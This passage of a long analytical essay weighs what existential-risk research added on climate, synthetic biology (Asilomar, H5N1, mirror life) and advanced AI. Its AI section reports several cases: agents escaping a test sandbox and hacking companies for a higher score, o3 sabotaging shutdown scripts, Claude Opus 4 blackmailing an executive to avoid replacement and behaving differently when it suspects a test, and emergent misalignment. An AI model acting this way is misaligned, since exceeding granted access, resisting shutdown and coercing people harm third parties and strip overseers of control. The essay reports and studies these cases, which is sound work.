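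*Climate Endgame* gives an 18% probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, which fits badly with the IPCC's ranges. If the probability outside each range is split evenly between high and low values, there is about a 17% chance of a sensitivity above 4°C and a 5% chance of one above 5°C, so the figure for 4.5°C should lie between the two. That is still too high to ignore, because a sensitivity of 4.5°C and a concentration of 700 ppm would eventually warm the world by almost 6°C.

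The outlook has improved most for emissions. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues reported that the world was heading for 2.1°C to 3.9°C of warming by 2100. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C under current policies, and between 2.3°C and 2.5°C if countries keep their pledges. The air now contains about 425 ppm of carbon dioxide. If the concentration rose by 2.5 ppm a year, it would take about 50 years to reach 550 ppm and 110 years to reach 700 ppm.

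*Climate change and longtermism*, a report by John Halstead, puts the chance of warming above 4.4°C at less than 1% if climate policy develops as seems likely. Kemp replies that nobody can foresee politics or technology a century ahead. He cites a 2018 study which found that rapid economic growth could raise the chance of emissions exceeding RCP8.5 to more than 35%, though he accepts that cheap renewable energy has since made that scenario increasingly unlikely.

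Tipping points are harder to include. A tipping point is a temperature beyond which a change keeps itself going. For example, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which makes it melt faster. Six of the 16 parts of the climate system covered by a recent assessment would probably tip at between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, including the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. Most of these changes would be slow or would do their damage through rising seas. In one simple model, however, certain low clouds break up at very high carbon dioxide levels and add about 8°C of warming, though nobody can give a reliable probability for this.

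To estimate the chance of extreme warming, researchers must combine these uncertainties. If there were a 10% chance of reaching 700 ppm and a 10% chance that the sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, the chance of both would be 1%. Tipping points would raise the figure by an unknown amount.

### From temperature to deaths

Estimating how many people climate change would kill requires more than a temperature projection. One study cited in *Climate Endgame* found that the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production in the four main maize regions rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Another estimated that around two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today. That estimate uses a high-emissions scenario that Burgess and colleagues consider implausible.

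Economic models suggest less alarming outcomes. A contributor to *The most important climate change uncertainty*, an online discussion, cites a model by Takakura and colleagues that adds up losses from heat, hunger, floods and other causes. The estimated cost in 2100 is about 2% of GDP with 2.7°C of warming, and between 5% and 10% with 4.4°C. Burgess and colleagues expect income per person to more than double in most countries this century, even in a pessimistic scenario.

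These results are good evidence against the idea that moderate warming will end civilisation by itself, but weak evidence about famine, because the world's poorest people earn so little that a famine could kill a great many of them with hardly any effect on world GDP. The models also mostly leave out wars and financial crises.

### Emissions, food and solar geoengineering

Governments can limit the danger at different points, and the measures differ most in what happens if another disaster strikes.

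| Measure | What it does | If another disaster strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | Lowers the whole range of possible warming | Warming already avoided stays avoided |
| Resilient food supply | Lets more people eat when harvests fail | Helps after a nuclear war or large eruption too |
| Solar geoengineering | Cools the Earth while it continues | May stop and let the hidden warming return |

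Cutting emissions is the only one of the three that deals with the cause. Its main weakness is delay, since power stations and factories last for decades. Emissions cuts also cannot guarantee safety if the climate turns out to be very sensitive.

Larger stocks, more varied crops and agreements to keep trade open can make the food supply more resilient, though they do not limit warming. Foods produced without sunlight are more useful in a nuclear winter than in a drought, but factories that can make them would help in both. The disadvantage is the cost of maintaining stocks and factories that may never be needed.

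The cheapest form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft spread fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It could cool the planet within a few years. But the particles fall out after a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them, and the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would still have its full warming effect.

If the injections stopped, the warming they had offset would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock. Suppose the particles offset 2°C of warming. At the recent pace of about a quarter of a degree per decade, the world would take some 80 years to warm that much, and farmers could adapt to part of it. After the injections stopped, most of that warming might arrive within a decade or so.

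Aaron Tang and Kemp concluded in 2021 that injections could make the typical outcome better than unchecked warming but the worst outcome worse. They were most worried that a nuclear war, a pandemic or a solar flare would end the injections and cause rapid warming just when people could least cope with it. If such a disaster had a 0.2% chance each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 18%. A short interruption would do little harm, and several countries could keep spare aircraft ready to resume the injections. The rapid warming would also be much smaller if governments used the particles to offset half a degree while they cut emissions, rather than two degrees instead of cutting them.

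Someone who looked only at climate change might count the injections simply as a reduction in risk, but someone taking the systems approach would also ask what else could fail, and would want emissions cuts and backup systems before relying on the injections.

### What the field added, and how to test it

Disaster researchers had studied vulnerability for decades, and climate sensitivity and tipping points were also known before existential risk researchers took them up. The field's own contribution was mostly to ask how the damage could reach everyone and whether survivors could recover. Those questions led its researchers to measure how much high temperatures had been neglected and to study what would happen if geoengineering failed during another catastrophe. Research on feeding people after a global disaster owes even more to the field. Jehn and colleagues trace its origins directly to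 the field's foundational texts. None of this research has yet produced a reliable probability that climate change will cause extinction.

The general claim behind the systems approach is that the same hazard does more damage where people are more vulnerable. Kemp illustrates it with the Maya city of Caracol, which survived one drought with little sign of trouble but fell into a lasting crisis during a similar one, when it was suffering from war and inequality. This is suggestive, but it is only one city and two droughts, and historians already knew the outcome. Researchers can find some weakness to blame after any collapse if they look hard enough. Cooke reports that critics make a similar complaint about normal accident theory, which holds that major accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. They find the theory vague and hard to test.

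For a proper test, researchers would have to identify the weakness in advance. They could use a model of the food trade to predict which countries will run short if two large exporters ban sales, then check the predictions the next time exporters do so. They could also follow up the finding that some societies took longer and longer to recover from setbacks before they collapsed. If slow recovery is a warning sign, it should predict which countries will have a crisis better than their income or past conflicts do. Good predictions would be a reason to trust the approach on regional crises, but they would not show that such crises can add up to extinction. That would require evidence that one country's failure makes the next one's more likely, and that nothing stops the process before it reaches the last survivors.

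## Synthetic biology: what the field added to biosafety

Biologists were already restricting their own experiments in 1975, 27 years before Bostrom published *Existential Risks*. By 2002 governments had rules on biosafety, which aims to prevent accidents with organisms, and on biosecurity, which aims to prevent theft and deliberate misuse. Existential risk researchers entered a field where many people already worked, as they did with climate change. They contributed only if they led someone to do something that biologists and health agencies were not already doing.

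### Asilomar and what it left out

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Some feared that a laboratory bacterium carrying foreign genes might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments and urged an international meeting. The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). Nearly all the participants were scientists.

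Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions to match the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment. The lowest requires laboratory coats and forbids eating at the bench, while the highest requires air locks, showers and filtered air. The participants also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They deferred some experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and with genes for toxins. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules, which it relaxed within a few years as the dangers came to seem smaller.

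The statement covers the safety of laboratory workers, the public, and other species. It does not mention weapons, ethics or human extinction. The Soviet Union was then running a secret weapons programme that, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), developed microbes that were more virulent and harder to treat. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that the participants did not discuss whom the technology would affect, and began to agree on guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability.

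### The H5N1 dispute

The next big argument centred on misuse. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic.

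In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the two journals to publish the papers without their methods. Flu researchers then announced a 60-day pause in the experiments, which ended up lasting a year. A meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) favoured full publication, and the board changed its mind after seeing revised papers. Both papers had appeared by June 2012. Supporters said the results would help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents replied that an accident or a copycat could cause the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and allowed them again in 2017, subject to case-by-case review.

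Virologists, epidemiologists and security advisers did nearly all the arguing in this dispute. The Cambridge centre was just starting, and existential risk researchers mainly used the episode later, as a source of data.

### A name for the worst cases

In 2017 Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security defined global catastrophic biological risks as events that could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" beyond the combined ability of governments and companies to control (quoted in *For the Good of the Globe*). The existential risk field contributed to this work through Open Philanthropy, which gave the centre $16 million that year.

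The definition has no minimum death toll, and it depends on people's ability to respond as well as on the disease. A virus that qualifies today might not once a good vaccine exists. Covid-19 arguably qualifies, because governments failed to contain it, yet *For the Good of the Globe* treats it as minor compared with what may still come. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, use a stricter definition that requires severe damage to civilisation that might jeopardise its long-term survival. *No Place to Hide*, by contrast, includes events that kill tens of millions. Comparing two estimates of this risk therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

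### Estimating the risk

Records of past epidemics are a reasonable guide to natural disease but a poor one to organisms that someone has designed. Marco Marani and colleagues concluded in 2021, from four centuries of epidemics, that one as severe as Covid-19 has about a 2% chance of occurring in any year.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who both worked at Bostrom's institute, therefore tried three other sources. The simplest was an informal survey at the institute's 2008 conference, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one.

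Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second estimate starts from laboratory accidents. An earlier risk assessment had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that American research on potential pandemic viruses would accidentally start a pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

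The third estimate extrapolates from attacks and wars. In past attacks with chemical or biological weapons, a tenfold rise in deaths made an attack about three times rarer. If that pattern continued without limit, the chance that an attack kills more than five billion people would be

(5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

If there is one attack a year and a one in ten chance that five billion deaths lead to extinction, the annual risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for wars gives 0.5 in a million.

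The attack calculation wrongly assumes that every attack kills at least one person. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents used to estimate a rate of one a year, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Counting only deadly attacks would make the result about forty times smaller.

To see what prevention is worth, Millett and Snyder-Beattie suppose that the world spends $250 billion over a century on bringing health systems up to international standards, and that this lowers existential risk by 1%. They also suppose that humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with ten billion people, or roughly 10¹⁶ years of life. The cost of saving one year of life is then

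cost ÷ (risk per century × years of life lost × reduction in risk)

For the survey's 2%, the result is $250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or 12.5 cents. The table gives the other results, including one in which benefits lose 5% of their value each year, so that distant generations hardly count.

| Source of the estimate | Existential risk per century | Cost per year of life | Cost with 5% discounting |
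|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Rich countries usually consider it worth paying up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life. If future generations count fully, all three estimates fall well below that limit. With discounting, only the survey estimate does, and it is the least rigorous of the three. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that even with discounting, it's better to work on the worst cases than on small attacks. That comparison holds for small attacks, but by their own figures, preventing disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people costs between $250,000 and $2.5 million per year of life, which overlaps with the range in the accident row.

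Other assumptions matter just as much. If one engineered pandemic in a million were existential, instead of one in 10,000, every cost in the accident row would be a hundred times higher. Thorstad's objection also applies, because if every century were as dangerous as Ord thinks this one is, humanity could expect only about five more centuries, and the costs in the third column would rise about 2,000 times. The accident estimate would then range from about $62,000 to more than $3 million. The paper makes a fair case for studying the risk further, which is one of its recommendations, but its estimates are not a sound basis for a budget.

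### Mirror life

Apart from engineered viruses, the biological danger that now worries the field most is mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once, so people would have to build it. Most experts think they are ten to thirty years from being able to do so.

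In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against ever doing so. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror bacteria or miss them.
2. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might multiply instead.
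3. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many other predators might be unable to digest them.
4. Some nutrients have no handedness, so mirror bacteria would not necessarily starve outside a laboratory.
5. They might therefore spread through soil and water and keep infecting people, animals and crops. Doctors could perhaps treat some patients, but nobody could treat an ecosystem.

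The group says only that it cannot rule out all this happening. If it did happen, the usual reasons for thinking that disease won't cause extinction would be much weaker. A virus has to reach isolated communities, and it may stop spreading if it kills its hosts too quickly. But a bacterium that lives in the environment does not need its victims to carry it, and it could destroy the food supply of people it never infected.

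Adamala and colleagues argue that no one should make mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, and that funders should not pay for attempts. They do not want new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

### Who raised the alarm

Chemists pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but hardly anyone followed this up. In 2019 about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, recalls that no immunologist was at the meeting. The foundation then awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror*, and public funders in China and Europe supported related research.

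Around the same time, somebody in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group suggested looking into the danger of mirror life. According to Ornes, the foundation began in 2019 to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose biosecurity work included mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt took his concerns to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists, who could not reassure him either. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. It included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant for creating mirror cells and now gave up that goal.

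The work on mirror life is the best evidence that the field added something to biosafety. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) confirms that nobody had thoroughly assessed the risks before. Immunologists might eventually have raised the alarm themselves, since several became worried once they were asked. But nobody asked them for 30 years after the chemists' warning, and the people who finally did were funded by a foundation that was looking for catastrophic risks.

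According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), a report from a Geneva foundation, mainstream public bodies funded the early science, while much of the support for the warnings came from longtermist and existential-risk networks. This gives outsiders a reason for caution, because a funder that looks for catastrophes is more likely to find them, including false ones. In this case, a false alarm is less likely because several of the scientists who signed had careers that gave them a motive to disagree.

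### The objections

Some biologists doubt that anyone could make a mirror organism in the foreseeable future. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who works on mirror molecules, says it lies "far beyond the reach of present-day science". A UK government note calls it "extremely difficult if even possible". This is a weak objection to a ban on making the organisms, because nothing is lost by banning something impossible, but a better one to restricting research that is useful now.

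Others doubt the danger itself. The biotechnologist Andy Ellington puts it at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Critics point out that some sugars on the surface of microbes already occur in both forms and the immune system can recognise both. According to slides on the National Academies website, the probability of catastrophe is "likely much lower than has been argued" and much more research should come before any moratorium.

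Researchers could safely test part of the risk from mirror bacteria by studying how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, without making anything alive. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against the bacteria, but there is less evidence about immunity. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said the immune question "shouldn't be hard to check" with a laboratory and funding.

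The hardest disagreement is about mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let researchers make mirror proteins quickly. Adamala opposes making them because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly easy. Zhu wants to develop them for medicine and thinks a mirror organism would still be a long way off. A ban on mirror ribosomes would hold back useful work, while a ban on whole mirror organisms would not, because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. Jonas's rule that the bad prognosis should take priority works unusually well for mirror bacteria, since creating them has a bad prognosis and leaving them uncreated does not.

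### What institutions have decided

In February 2025, fifty years after the first meeting there, a conference at Asilomar issued a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said they will not pay for work towards mirror organisms. Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse.

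The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for "red lines" and a dedicated global forum in its March 2026 brief, *Mirror Life*, which is not legally binding. Ireland said in February 2026 that he saw no sign of a general moratorium, but in July he wrote in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that he knew of no group still trying to make a mirror organism.

The bodies involved are not entirely independent. Some of the scientists behind the warning founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has received money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the charity Founders Pledge and Sloan. The fund helped pay for an American policy meeting described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). It also provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, which is preparing recommendations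 for governments. The field has been very effective at getting the subject discussed, so the number of meetings is poor evidence of how many people reached the same view on their own.

### Screening, oversight, sewage and masks

Careful companies that make DNA to order help protect against engineered organisms by comparing each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Large suppliers formed a consortium for this in 2009, so the practice did not come from existential risk research. However, a customer whom one company refuses can try another. Esvelt helped to found SecureDNA, which offers companies free screening, so price is no longer a reason to skip it.

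The rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA are patchy. In 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. British guidance from October 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory.

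Trump's order also suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes microbes more harmful or contagious, until a new policy was ready. A funding rule does not apply to privately funded laboratories. WHO has a framework for reviewing risky research before it starts, but states can ignore it.

Health agencies test sewage for diseases they already know, such as polio and Covid-19. These tests would miss an unfamiliar microbe that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommended tools that do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project Esvelt's group helped start, now sequences the genetic material in sewage and looks for anything spreading fast. A mirror organism might escape this too, because ordinary sequencing relies on natural enzymes. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*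 (Nield, November 2026) reported a possible way to detect one.

Good masks protect against almost any airborne disease, known or unknown. Hospitals stock them for doctors and nurses. But in a sufficiently lethal pandemic, the people who run power stations and waterworks might stay at home, and more people could die because those services failed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest rehearsing for this cheaply by paying companies or workers a bounty if they keep essential services running for a year without anyone catching flu.

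Existential risk researchers also want more support for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. In 2017 its support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Arms-control experts had wanted a stronger treaty for decades. The existential risk researchers' contribution to all these measures was mostly a shift in emphasis towards unknown microbes and keeping society running.

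### Can AI turn a novice into a biologist?

Dangerous biology takes practical skill as well as information, and the need for skill has protected people so far. AI models now outperform experts on written tests about laboratory work, so they might supply some of the missing skill. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this possibility in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, randomly assigning 153 novices to have either access to AI models or the internet without them.

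Four of the 77 people with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, the team estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

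The trial is good evidence that AI models with high scores on written tests did not turn novices into competent biologists in 2025, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also did not test trained biologists, who might gain more from AI because they can already do the manual work.

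The trial also cannot show what newer models do. Repeating it with the same tasks would show whether the gap between the groups is growing. But the first trial's results appeared about six months after it ended, and by then companies had released better models.

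## Advanced AI: the case in which the field created the subject

Climate scientists and biologists were studying the dangers in their fields long before existential risk researchers joined them. A few writers had warned for more than a century that machines might outdo people, but almost nobody worked on the dangers of AI until people in or close to the existential risk field set up institutes to do so. Governments followed about twenty years later.

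### From Butler to Bletchley

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer farming sheep in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory to machines in a letter to a newspaper. He argued that machines were improving much faster than animals and predicted, half in jest, that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned Butler in a 1951 lecture, where he said he expected thinking machines to overtake people and eventually take control. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described how this might happen. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it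 was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

None of these writers started a research programme, but Eliezer Yudkowsky did, though it was not the one he intended. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good. Within a few years he decided that this was a mistake and began working on how to give a machine safe goals. This history supports the transhumanist account of the field's origins better than anything in the climate or biology cases, since AI safety research began partly as an attempt to fix a plan for building superintelligence.

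Bostrom's institute turned to AI around 2010, and *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers from universities and companies in Puerto Rico. They produced an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for grants. Until then most AI researchers had regarded the subject as science fiction.

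In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement about AI. It called for treating the danger that AI might wipe out humanity as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (reprinted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked, and set up an institute to test new models.

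American officials have since gone further, intervening twice in the early summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

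### The argument in four steps

The usual case for treating AI as an existential risk goes as follows:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability in most of the skills that give people power, such as research, planning and persuasion.
2. Their goals may differ from what their developers intended.
3. Power and resources help with almost any goal, and a system that someone has switched off can achieve none, so very different goals would favour gaining power and avoiding shutdown.
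4. People may fail to notice the problem, or to correct it, before it is too late.

According to the argument, a machine could threaten people without hating them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, both quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), point out that an indifferent system could use the atoms in human bodies for something else.

Because every step has to hold, the probabilities multiply. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, divided a similar argument into six claims and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He gave a 65% chance that people could build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, 80% that they would have strong incentives to, and 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. The last three claims were that some systems would seek power in very harmful ways (65%),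 that they would permanently disempower humanity (40%), and that this would be an existential catastrophe (95%). The result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

If the first claim is now certain, the estimate rises to about 8%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. The method has a known bias: people rarely give any single step a probability near 100%, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to make it look weaker. The method also leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

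In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that, even if no AI sought power, companies and governments could replace people with AI one job at a time, each time for sensible reasons, until people had no influence left. If nobody died and society kept running, this would be an existential catastrophe under the broad definitions but not under the narrow one.

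### Which steps have evidence?

There is now a great deal of evidence for the first step. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Progress also seems to be speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures OpenAI published on how well 13 of its models predict text. They found that this measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

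An experiment from 2025 supports the second step. Jan Betley, Owain Evans (formerly of Bostrom's institute) and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Nothing in the examples mentioned ethics or people. The team then asked the model ordinary questions on other subjects. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples said that the user wanted flawed code for a class on security. Developers can therefore change a model's behaviour far more widely than they intend. But the team selected questions that brought out the effect, and a model that talks about enslaving people may have no lasting aim of doing so.

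The third step began as a logical argument. Suppose a system's history can end in ten ways, nine of which require it to stay switched on. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, there is a nine in ten chance that the goal will favour staying on. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind. However, developers do not pick goals at random, and they train systems to accept correction. The proofs show why that training is necessary, but they do not establish whether it works.

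In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. This is close to what the third step predicts, since the agents pursued a harmless-sounding goal by acquiring access nobody had given them. There is no sign that they sought the access for anything else.

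In 2025 Palisade Research, an American safety group, tested whether models would accept correction by giving them a series of simple mathematics problems and warning them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that this instruction conflicted with the instruction to finish the problems, and found that o3 complied once told clearly that the shutdown came first. Palisade then tried clearer wordings and still found resistance in some models. Correction can therefore fail in a laboratory for reasons as ordinary as conflicting instructions. The argument that AI poses an existential risk depends on a system being able to hold out against people determined to stop it, and no experiment has shown this.

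### Asking AI researchers

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller carried out an early survey in 2012 and 2013, republished as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked respondents by what year machines would have an even chance of doing most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because a few respondents chose years in the very distant future and nobody could choose a year in the past.

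The largest published survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In the autumn of 2023 they invited people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals to take part, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those they reached. Different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction.

| What might happen | Answers | Median | Mean |
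|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the probability in the second row cannot be higher than that in the first, yet its median is twice as high. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

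Questions about timing had a similar problem. Respondents thought there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't expect the same chance for every occupation until 2116. They also thought AI would take 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but it took three.

Grace started AI Impacts, the project behind these surveys, at Bostrom's institute, so the field has also produced much of the evidence that others share its worries. That is a reason to check the method, but the respondents were ordinary AI researchers, and their answer has been stable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) records that the median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5% in 2016. People who choose to attend events on the subject are far more worried. *Views on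 AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5% before a public event at Harvard.

Many AI researchers have not thought much about the argument they are judging. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument's third step. Researchers who doubt the argument may still be right. But while the 5% figure shows that concern is common among the people who build AI, it doesn't show that they reached that figure by examining the argument.

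### Tests and safety cases

A developer can measure what a model is able to do much more easily than what it will do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests that simulate a large part of an attack. Novices might try the main steps of making a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without, as in the laboratory trial that found no significant benefit from AI in 2025. Companies use such tests to decide when safeguards are required, naming a dangerous ability in advance and promising particular protections if a model turns out to have it. Sixteen companies made commitments of this kind at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

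These promises depend on good tests. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better ones, it warned that capability tests were not on track to play the role people expected of them. The online essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives one reason: companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it cannot do certain things, but models now pass most of the tests that could have shown this.

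Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4 model manage email at a fictional company, where it could blackmail an executive over an affair to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test.

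Developers increasingly combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest kind, they argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm. As models improve, developers have to argue instead that their safeguards would stop the model from doing such harm or that the model would not try. Ord and colleagues' warning about particle accelerators also applies here, since a very low risk estimate means little if the argument behind it may be flawed.

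Outsiders can look for such flaws only if a company lets them. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers cannot check METR's conclusions.

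### Alignment, company rules and laws

Alignment research tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Most companies rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. Jan Leike, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, helped create the method. Its main weakness is that people can only reward what they can judge, so the training may reinforce answers that are wrong but persuasive.

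Companies do not claim to have solved the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved it well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Companies can also weaken their own rules. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

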